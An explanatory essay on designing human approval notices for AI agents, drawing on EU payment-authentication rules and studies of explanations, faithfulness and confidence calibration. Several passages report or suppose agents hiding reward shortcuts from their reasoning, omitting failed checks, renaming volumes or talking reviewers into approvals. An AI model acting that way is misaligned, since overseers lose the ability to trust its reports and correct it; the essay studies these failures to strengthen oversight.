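European law has for years required a factual notice for remote electronic payments, such as bank transfers on a website. The bank usually has to confirm the customer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, for example a password and a phone. Because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) adds a safeguard called dynamic linking.

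Article 5, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, requires that the payer be told the amount and the payee. The bank's system then generates a code for that amount and payee, and the bank may accept the code only for that payment. If either detail changes, the code becomes invalid. Approval of an agent's call should likewise lapse if the call's arguments change. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, notes that the regulation does not prescribe a technical method.

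The bank also has to protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage. Otherwise, malicious software could display a €50 payment while the payer approves one for €5,000. The equivalent for agents is to prevent the agent from writing or altering the factual part of a notice. But the agent may still control the names that appear there. An agent that can rename volumes could call the payroll volume "old-test" before proposing to delete it, which is another reason to include the volume's permanent identifier and list the services that use the volume.

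When a payer approves a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to match the total amount and the specified payees. For the agent that was about to make 100 payments of $50 to the wrong supplier, this rule would produce one notice showing $5,000 and the supplier's name. If the final amount isn't known yet, the approval covers the maximum that the payer agreed to. An agent that books travel could similarly ask for one approval for a hotel costing up to a stated price.

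Lawmakers plan to keep the rule. The Council of the EU's (2026) compromise text for a new payment services regulation again requires a link to a specific amount and payee. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, and that the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament before it could become law. The rule's survival suggests that banks can operate it at scale, but it doesn't show that payers read the amount and the payee.

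Showing the amount and payee also doesn't stop every fraudulent payment. A payer who believes a fraudster's story can read both correctly and still approve, and the Council's text has separate provisions on fraudulent payments that the payer authorised. In the invoice case, the equivalent facts would be the file name and the recipient, and both look fine. Amount and payee work well for payments because they describe most of the consequence. For a deletion, the comparable facts are what still uses the data and whether a backup exists, and for a message, they are the recipient and where the contents came from. A gate could therefore use a short template for each kind of action instead of one long form for everything.

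### The cost of a fuller notice

The median decision took twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and the volunteers rated the work as much more demanding. They did it for about 20 minutes, but an administrator would have to do it every week alongside other work.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. However, 57.9% wanted permanent records of what the agent did. The notice can therefore contain only the facts that bear on the decision, as long as the full log is available on request.

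The formula for when to ask can also show which actions deserve the fuller notice. Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger caught about 31 more of every 100 violations. At $60 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 28 cents. People also refused about 6 more of every 100 legitimate requests, which adds roughly $2.90 per request if each refusal costs $50. The fuller notice is then worth its total cost of about $3.20 when

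*p* × *L* × 0.31 > $3.20

or when the expected loss from running the action, *p* × *L*, is above about $10. Deleting a volume with $20,000 at stake passes this test if the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 1,900. For a reversible action with $5 at stake, a refusal would cost little, but the reading time alone would not be worth it unless the chance of a mistake was above 18%.

These thresholds are rough, because half the requests in the experiment were violations and the volunteers knew their job was to judge them. A reviewer who sees one dangerous request a month will probably catch a smaller share with either kind of notice.

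Zhong and colleagues would avoid most of this effort by letting agents make reversible changes freely and showing the user the results at the end. European Commission rules for payments also reserve the full procedure for riskier cases, exempting small purchases, repeat payments to a payee the customer has already confirmed, and payments that an automatic analysis rates as low-risk. If the analysis cannot rate a payment as low-risk, the bank must use the full procedure. Banks that use the exemptions must also monitor their fraud rates and give them to the authorities on request, and the value limit for the automatic exemption depends on those rates. "Always allow" has no such check, and the permission stays in force however many mistakes the agent makes under it.

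The operations agent's 52 notices a week would take the administrator about 29 minutes in the ledger's fuller format and 14 minutes as conventional prompts. If only five of them concerned live storage, using the ledger's format for just those five would add less than a minute and a half to the 14 minutes.

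## Giving the agent's reasons

The facts in a notice describe an action and its effects, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. In the disk-space case, the agent might give this explanation, or rationale:

> I chose "old-test" because the name suggests a finished experiment, so I inferred that nobody uses the volume.

The administrator could not see this weak inference from the command alone. Another agent could propose the same command after finding a message in which the volume's owner agreed to the deletion. The administrator should treat the two proposals very differently, but can distinguish them only by the agents' reasons.

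An agent's stated reason can also show that it misread the request. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name. If the agent had said "I chose the closest match", the user would have known it was guessing.

"It appears unused" gives the administrator only the agent's conclusion, whereas "I inferred it from the name" gives the basis for it, which the administrator can judge. If the agent doesn't state its basis, the gate's log can still show that the agent never checked what uses the volume, but not that the agent relied on the name.

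This is a good argument for including a rationale if the rationale helps reviewers make better decisions and is true. There are problems with both conditions.

### Do reasons help people decide?

Most of the evidence comes from simpler AI systems that recommend an answer and explain it. The main danger in these studies is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, or answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. In earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate than the people, so an explanation would have raised their scores even if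 it only made them trust the AI blindly.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short written argument on the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them, but these averages combine two opposite effects. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes on those reviews were mostly obvious to people, which may have taught them to be wary.

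The arguments for the logic questions are the closest to an agent's rationale. The AI could not write good ones, so one of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong option in the same tone as the rest. Today's language models can write a plausible argument for almost any action, so such an argument is weak evidence that the action is right.

At an approval gate, two effects that cancel out in accuracy may still differ in cost. Suppose a rationale makes the administrator catch five fewer of every 100 unwanted deletions and refuse five fewer of every 100 wanted ones. If an unwanted deletion costs $20,000 and a needless refusal costs $50, the rationale costs more than it saves if more than about 1 in 400 proposed deletions is unwanted.

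#### When the explanation repeats the mistake

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing something else.

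The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, along with the carbohydrates that each suggested replacement would save and how similar it would taste. A careful participant could therefore have noticed that something on the plate was missing from the list. Few did, as the shares of people who picked the right ingredient show:

| Questions | No AI | AI suggestion with explanation | The same, with a design that forces thought |
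|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Every group that had the AI's help could see an explanation, so the fall from 49% to 8% is the combined effect of the suggestion and the explanation. A suggestion alone might have caused as large a fall. But the explanation didn't protect people, even though it contained the evidence of the mistake.

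The last column combines three designs. One hid the AI's suggestion until the participant asked for it, another made participants decide first and then let them change their answer, and the third imposed a 30-second wait. These designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did far better in those cases. Participants found these designs more complex. Across all the designs, participants who liked and trusted the one they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so asking reviewers which notice they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

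#### When explanations do help

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was the path it had taken, and when the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

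In the largest mazes, people who saw the path highlighted accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggested exit. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people tried that version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

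An agent's rationale is more like the written directions than the highlighted path, because the reader has to work out how the text relates to the system it describes. Every wrong answer in the maze studies also came with a visible error, which anyone who followed the path would find. An agent's rationale lacks this feature, so the administrator could reread "The name suggests a finished experiment" and still not know that payroll uses the volume. A list of attached services is closer to the highlighted path, because it makes the mistake easy to see.

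### How people read an agent's own account

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, its actions and the reasons for them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

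The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a list of the task's requirements with the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the list. The study used different tasks for each design, which may explain some of the difference, but the participants' comments support the ranking. Several people who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical, though a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

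For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged finished answers with the new display and with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
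| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't reduce this kind of mistake. People who made the mistake also felt surer with the new display. The figures are rough because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for the time saved includes no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also redo the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

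The researchers suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A gate that turned "I checked that the volume is unused" into a green tick would have the same flaw.

The assumptions were better received. Many participants in the second study praised them, and two used them to find errors. This fits the case for a rationale, because an administrator who reads "I assumed that the name is accurate" knows what to check, while a tick suggests that somebody has already checked the name.

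In these studies, people review answers at leisure after the agent has finished, whereas an administrator deciding on a pending deletion has less time and usually less material. The studies also mostly examine what people do with an agent's account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) starts with a more basic matter, the content of the summaries that agents write about their own work.

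### Are the reasons true?

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the agent's decision, whether or not its claims are true. Suppose the agent picked the volume because its name suggested that nobody uses it. The rationale "I inferred from the name that nobody uses it" is then faithful, even though payroll uses the volume. If the agent instead wrote that the volume is large and the disk is almost full, the rationale would be unfaithful, even though both statements are correct.

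The administrator needs to know whether the volume is in use and what led the agent to choose it. Recorded facts can show only the first.

#### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by changing something that might influence its decision and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They use this indirect method because nobody can simply read the model's true reasons and compare them with the stated ones.

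Suppose a company runs the operations agent 100 times with the volume named "old-test" and 100 times with the same volume named "data-7". If the agent proposes the deletion 80 times under the first name and 10 times under the second, the name strongly influences its decision. If only 20 of the 80 explanations mention the name, most of them omit what probably led the agent to propose the deletion.

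Another test changes the reasoning itself. A tester stops the model partway through its reasoning, inserts a sentence such as "the payroll service uses this volume", and lets the model continue. If it proposes the deletion just as often as before, the written reasoning probably had little influence on the choice. This test only makes sense for text that the model writes before it decides, because an explanation written afterward can't have caused the choice.

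The first test detects only the influences that somebody thought to test, and both tests give averages over many runs. An administrator who learns that 75% of an agent's explanations are incomplete still doesn't know whether the one on the screen is incomplete.

#### Training can make reasons less open

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task. By mistake, the training process also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

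The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

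Unlike the reasoning in that run, the explanation in a notice is written for a reader, and it may be even more exposed to this problem. Suppose a company trains its agent on past approvals and refusals. Administrators refuse deletions when the agent admits that it guessed from the name, and they approve them when it writes that the volume "appears unused". The agent could learn to check more carefully or to stop mentioning its guesses, which is much easier. Refusals would become rarer either way, so the company couldn't tell from the approval rate which had happened.

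#### Leaving out what went wrong

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, so a model can behave better and still give a less complete account of what it did.

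Such an omission in a notice could change the administrator's decision. Suppose the operations agent queries the storage system for services that use "old-test", and the system denies the request because the agent lacks permission. The agent then writes, "I found no services using this volume." That is literally true, but the administrator will take it to mean that the agent looked and found nothing. The gate's log would contain the denied request, which is a good reason to include failed checks among the recorded facts.

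OpenAI adds that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so it is worth telling an agent to report every check that failed. The log is still necessary because the model may not follow that instruction, just as it may not follow an instruction to ask first.

### Why Anthropic hides the reasons from its automatic reviewer

While building the automatic reviewer for Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether an agent's reasons help a reviewer to judge its actions. A version that saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls judged overeager actions better than one that also saw the agent's own messages and the tool results. If an agent's reasons helped human reviewers, they should have helped the automatic one too.

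Anthropic kept the version with less information. The engineers worried that the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that an action is "safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". They wanted the reviewer to judge the agent's actions and ignore what it wrote about them. They also think a shorter record is easier to read.

The result is suggestive but not strong. Anthropic doesn't report how large the drop was, and the set of real overeager actions had only 52 cases. The weaker version received both the agent's reasons and the tool results, so the tool results or the length of the record may have caused the drop, rather than the reasons.

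A third version, which was given only the tool calls, missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's words were therefore worth including, which supports quoting the original request in a notice.

Unlike this automatic reviewer, a human administrator can call the payroll department or may remember what the volume is for. But people can be persuaded in the same way. Bansal and colleagues found that the explanations in their study led people to accept wrong answers.

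An agent's reasoning can still be useful. Anthropic points out that some actions look harmless while the reasoning behind them reveals a bad intention, and that a separate monitor which reads the reasoning could catch these. So it makes sense to give more weight to a rationale that counts against the action than to one that supports it. An administrator who reads "I am guessing from the name" has a good reason to stop the deletion, but learns very little from "I am sure that nobody uses this", because a careful agent and a careless one could both write it.

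This use of admissions works only while agents keep making them. A company that stops actions based on an agent's admissions should be very careful about training the agent on those decisions, or it may repeat Google's accident.

### Safer ways to include reasons

One response is to **link every reason to evidence**, as the consent ledger does with its consequence statements. The maze studies support doing this when the link makes a mistake easy to see. But a link can reassure people who never open it. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants accepted wrong answers because they came with supporting evidence, and several didn't look at every screenshot behind a claim. One participant complained that citations forced users to follow the agent's path.

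That complaint is about the main weakness of links that the agent chooses. An agent that believes "old-test" is unused might link to the volume's name and creation date, which are accurate but don't show whether the volume is in use. It is better for the gate to choose the evidence, as it chooses the facts in the fuller notice.

The notice can also **keep the agent's reasons apart from the recorded facts**:

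> **Recorded by the storage system:** The payroll service last wrote to this volume yesterday at 18:04.
>
> **Unverified explanation from the agent:** "The name suggests a finished experiment, so I inferred that nobody uses the volume."

The rationale is most useful here because it conflicts with the facts. The administrator can see that the agent is wrong and why, and can tell it to check for attached services before proposing more deletions. If the notice combined the rationale and the facts in one paragraph, the agent's confident tone could easily hide the conflict.

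The order in which a notice presents information probably matters too. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests showing the facts first and revealing the explanation only after the administrator has made a provisional choice. This would take longer and annoy people, so it suits permanent deletions much better than routine edits. Applying the result to agents is still a guess, because the participants were choosing ingredients, not approving an agent's actions.

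A third option is to make the agent **state what could go wrong**. Bansal and colleagues tested something similar by having the AI explain its two most likely answers instead of one, so that people also saw the counter-argument. One version always did this, and another did it only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. The second version made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but it didn't significantly improve their final accuracy. People who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one themselves.

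A reviewer has an easier task in this respect. An administrator who doubts a deletion can refuse it or ask for another check without knowing which volume to delete instead. A counter-argument may therefore help more in a notice than it did in the experiment, though it would probably also lead reviewers to refuse more good requests.

An agent that is confident and wrong may not think of the relevant danger, so a fixed question for each kind of action would help. For deletions, it could be "What would make this deletion a mistake?" A useful answer would be "Another service may still use the volume, and I have not checked," because the gate can look that up before it sends the notice. An answer such as "deleting data can cause data loss" applies to every deletion and only makes the notice longer.

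Finally, the gate could have **a second model criticise the proposal**. None of the experiments above tested this on human reviewers, so the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic's result suggests giving the critic the user's request, the exact call and the recorded facts, but not the agent's explanation, because the critic may adopt the agent's view of the situation. The critic should be a different model from the agent, so that it doesn't simply share the agent's assumptions.

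However, a critic can be as persuasive and as wrong as an agent. The law school questions show that it is easy to write a decent argument for any answer, and a model told to find objections will find one to nearly every deletion. The administrator would then have to read two plausible texts without a better way to choose between them.

A critic would be more useful if it had to name a specific fact that would make the action a mistake, for example that the payroll service still writes to the volume. The gate could then check this against the storage system and show the objection unless the check disproves it. The administrator would read about the payroll service's last write instead of having to judge which model's argument was better.

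## Reporting how confident the agent is

Suppose the notice about "old-test" also includes the line "Confidence: 90%". A number is quicker to read than a written reason, and the administrator can compare it with the numbers on other notices. But the 90% could mean at least four different things.

| 90% could be the chance that... | How the agent could be wrong | What the administrator could check |
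|---|---|---|
| the task succeeds | Deleting the volume frees too little space | The size of the volume |
| this step is correct | The command names another volume | The volume's permanent identifier |
| the user wants the action | The user wanted old log files compressed instead | The user's original request |
| no harm follows | Payroll uses the volume | The list of attached services |

An agent can be justifiably sure about one of these and badly wrong about another. It may be 99% sure, correctly, that the command will delete the volume and free 400 gigabytes, even though the administrator would never have allowed the deletion. The PocketOS deletion was also technically successful.

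IMDA's framework leaves this choice open, so the notice should spell out the claim, for example "90% sure that no service uses this volume".

Most of the research is about whether the task succeeds, because a test can check that. Whether the agent has permission to act is harder to study, because it depends on what a particular person wanted. So even a confidence score that does well in these experiments may be a poor guide to whether the administrator wants "old-test" deleted.

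### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort the agent's reports into bands, such as 80–90%, and compare the average report in each band with the share of successes. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |average report in band *b* − share of successes in band *b*|

The sum covers all the bands, *n*ᵦ is the number of actions in band *b*, and *N* is the total number of actions.

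The Brier score instead compares each report with its own outcome. If *p*ᵢ is the reported probability for action *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails, then

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent that always reports 50% gets 0.25. The score rewards honesty because, if an action's true chance of success is *q* and the agent reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

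Discrimination is how well the score separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(success scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

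Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence for each of 100 actions and 60 of them succeed. The calibration gap is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33. The table compares this with two other ways of reporting confidence on the same 100 actions.

| Reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
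|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for 50 actions, of which 40 succeed, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 succeed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

An agent that reports 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the administrator can't tell which notices deserve attention. With the mixed reports, an administrator who read only the 50 notices marked "40%" would see 30 of the 40 failures. If the agent reported 95% and 90% instead of 80% and 40%, calibration would be much worse, but the AUROC would still be 0.71 because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

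Both kinds of partial failure occur in practice. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate for the 87 that the researchers counted was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for reporting 50% every time. However, its AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, because it resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. With so few successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate.

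The model also chose the problems, which probably made its overconfidence look worse, because a model that picks problems it rates as solvable will have overestimated its chances on many of them. Approval gates have the same difficulty, because an agent mostly proposes actions it already rates as right, and it will have overrated many of them.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to **ask the model to state one**. This works with any model, but the score is generated text, with no guarantee that it matches how often the model is right.

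**Repeated sampling** has the model answer the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the score. If the operations agent proposed "old-test" in nine of ten attempts, the score would be 90%. But if the misleading name led to all nine proposals, their agreement doesn't show whether anyone uses the volume.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. They measure how predictable the wording of a command was, not whether the command is wise. They are also unavailable for many commercial models.

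A separate judge can read the record of the agent's work and estimate how likely the agent is to succeed. The judge may detect checks the agent skipped, but it can also make the same assumptions as the agent.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on finished work by agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. A different model, Qwen-3.8 27B, acted as judge. The agents succeeded on 39% of the office tasks and 73% of the coding tasks.

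| How the judge produced the score | Office tasks: ECE | Office tasks: AUROC | Coding tasks: ECE | Coding tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a probability | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Judged success ten times and took the share of "true" | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Used token probabilities for the agent's final action | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Split success into claims and scored each one | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

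The token probabilities looked well calibrated on the coding tasks only because they stayed close to the average success rate. Their AUROC was no better than chance, as it would be for an agent that reported 60% confidence every time.

In the last method, by King and colleagues, a model breaks "the agent completed the task" into smaller claims. It then attaches evidence from the agent's record to each claim and marks the claim as supported, undermined or unverified. The judge estimates a probability for each claim, and the program multiplies them. This costs 4 to 7 cents per estimate.

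The calibration is much better, but the method still doesn't distinguish successes from failures well. Its Brier score on the office tasks was 0.24, about what you would get by reporting the average success rate, 39%, every time. A more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't solve the problem either. When it simply stated a probability for the office tasks, its ECE was 0.58 and its AUROC was 0.50.

The separate claims may be more useful to a reviewer than the final number. For "old-test", a judge might be 99% sure that the deletion frees enough space, 90% sure that the administrator accepts deletions, and 50% sure that no service uses the volume. If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 45%. The separate estimates show an administrator that the main thing to check is whether a service uses the volume, which the 45% alone does not show. However, King and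 colleagues scored work that was already finished, whereas a notice needs the estimate before the deletion.

### Coding agents that expected to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) studied how estimates of success change over the course of a task. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. For each task, one agent wrote the code, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the code would work. The estimating agent could read files but couldn't run tests.

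The agent gave confidence estimates before the work began, three times during it, and after the code was finished. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
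| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Across models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions for successful tasks put it below 30%. A high score was therefore weak evidence that the code worked.

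Seeing the finished code seemed to make the models slightly worse at telling successes from failures. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are in the same direction for all three models. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimating agent first put the chance of success at 45% because it doubted that the exact name of a setting could be found without outside information. After reading code that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. An agent that has just planned how to delete "old-test" could be reassured by its own plan in the same way.

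#### Looking for bugs and rescaling

Asking the agent to look for bugs before stating its confidence reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One change that failed was a single line meant to add a field to a website's output. An agent doing a normal review gave it an 85% chance of success. An agent told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave the field out.

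For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so it made the model more cautious without helping it tell them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failed code, which suggests that these models found some real problems, though the differences could also be due to chance. The bug-hunting reviews cost about twice as much, 52 cents per task instead of 23.

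Kaddour and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, a simple way to correct scores using past results. It replaces each reported score *s* with

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the outcomes of earlier tasks. For GPT, the only model with a reported result, this reduced the ECE to 0.01, far below what the search for bugs achieved. Rescaling is cheap, and anyone who wants to display a score should do it. But it can't improve discrimination, because it normally keeps the scores in the same order. Since GPT's scores barely separated good code from bad, most of the corrected scores would end up close to 35%.

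Agreement between models didn't mean much either, and treating three confident models as three independent opinions would have been badly misleading. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, counting anything above 50% as a prediction of success. The shared prediction was correct in only 13% of those cases.

#### Doubt in the middle of a task

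An approval request normally comes partway through a task, so estimates from that stage matter most for notices. In the experiment, Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was lower than its actual success rate. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a gate that asked a person whenever it dropped below 50% would mostly be responding to how long the agent had been working.

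*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports the opposite drift in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked through coding tasks. In that study, the model doing the work also gave the estimates. The direction of the drift may therefore depend on the source of the estimate, which makes a fixed threshold even harder to justify.

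*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why confidence estimates are weak in the middle of a task. The study tested five openly available models on difficult research questions. Confidence at the end separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but none of the measures tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, so an early estimate could refer to an approach that the agent later dropped.

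Confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Commands can change files, which makes it harder to start again with a different approach. These tasks are closer to the operations agent's work, so its doubts partway through a task may be useful. But the AUROCs measure how well confidence predicted the success of the whole task, and an agent can free the disk space, pass every test of success and still delete something the administrator wanted to keep.

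### Newer models make different mistakes

Kaddour and colleagues tested models that are now about a year old. Some later models are still overconfident, but others have become too cautious.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and rate their own work, then compared the ratings with scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, and several times gave ratings in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50%. Opus 5, however, usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. On one very hard program, both newer models guessed around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

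Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar difference between companies' models on questions about financial documents. When the agents received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers and got 83% of them right. Claude Fable 5 got 95% right among the answers where it reported at least 90% confidence, almost exactly the average confidence it reported for them. The automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so the real gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller. Even so, a reviewer could learn little from its scores, because they were all at least 90%.

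Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 was 13 to 15 points too optimistic, while the smaller models were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overrated their results on average, but that their calibration improved with more information, which is another reason to have the gate look up which services use a volume before anyone asks the agent how sure it is.

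The newest comparison, *NIBench* (2026), covers judgments about scientific claims in brain imaging rather than stated probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate overall, but Claude was too certain in 18 judgments and too cautious in 11, while Astra was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22. So the same company's models don't always err in the same direction. A company that replaces its agent's model should assume that "90%" now means something different and recheck the scores before using them.

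### Training an agent on its own failures

Rather than correct the scores afterwards, a developer can train the model to give better ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. The agent played text games with household tasks and had to state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. It attempted each training task six times. When an attempt ended, the training process rewarded every step's confidence *c* according to the final outcome *Y*, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

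reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This turns the Brier score into a reward, so the agent earns the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of success. Hathidara added small rewards for following the required format and for spreading out the confidence scores or keeping them away from 0% and 100%.

The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning that failure was common. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts ran longer. An agent that always reported 6% would have had an ECE close to zero.

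Discrimination also improved somewhat. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

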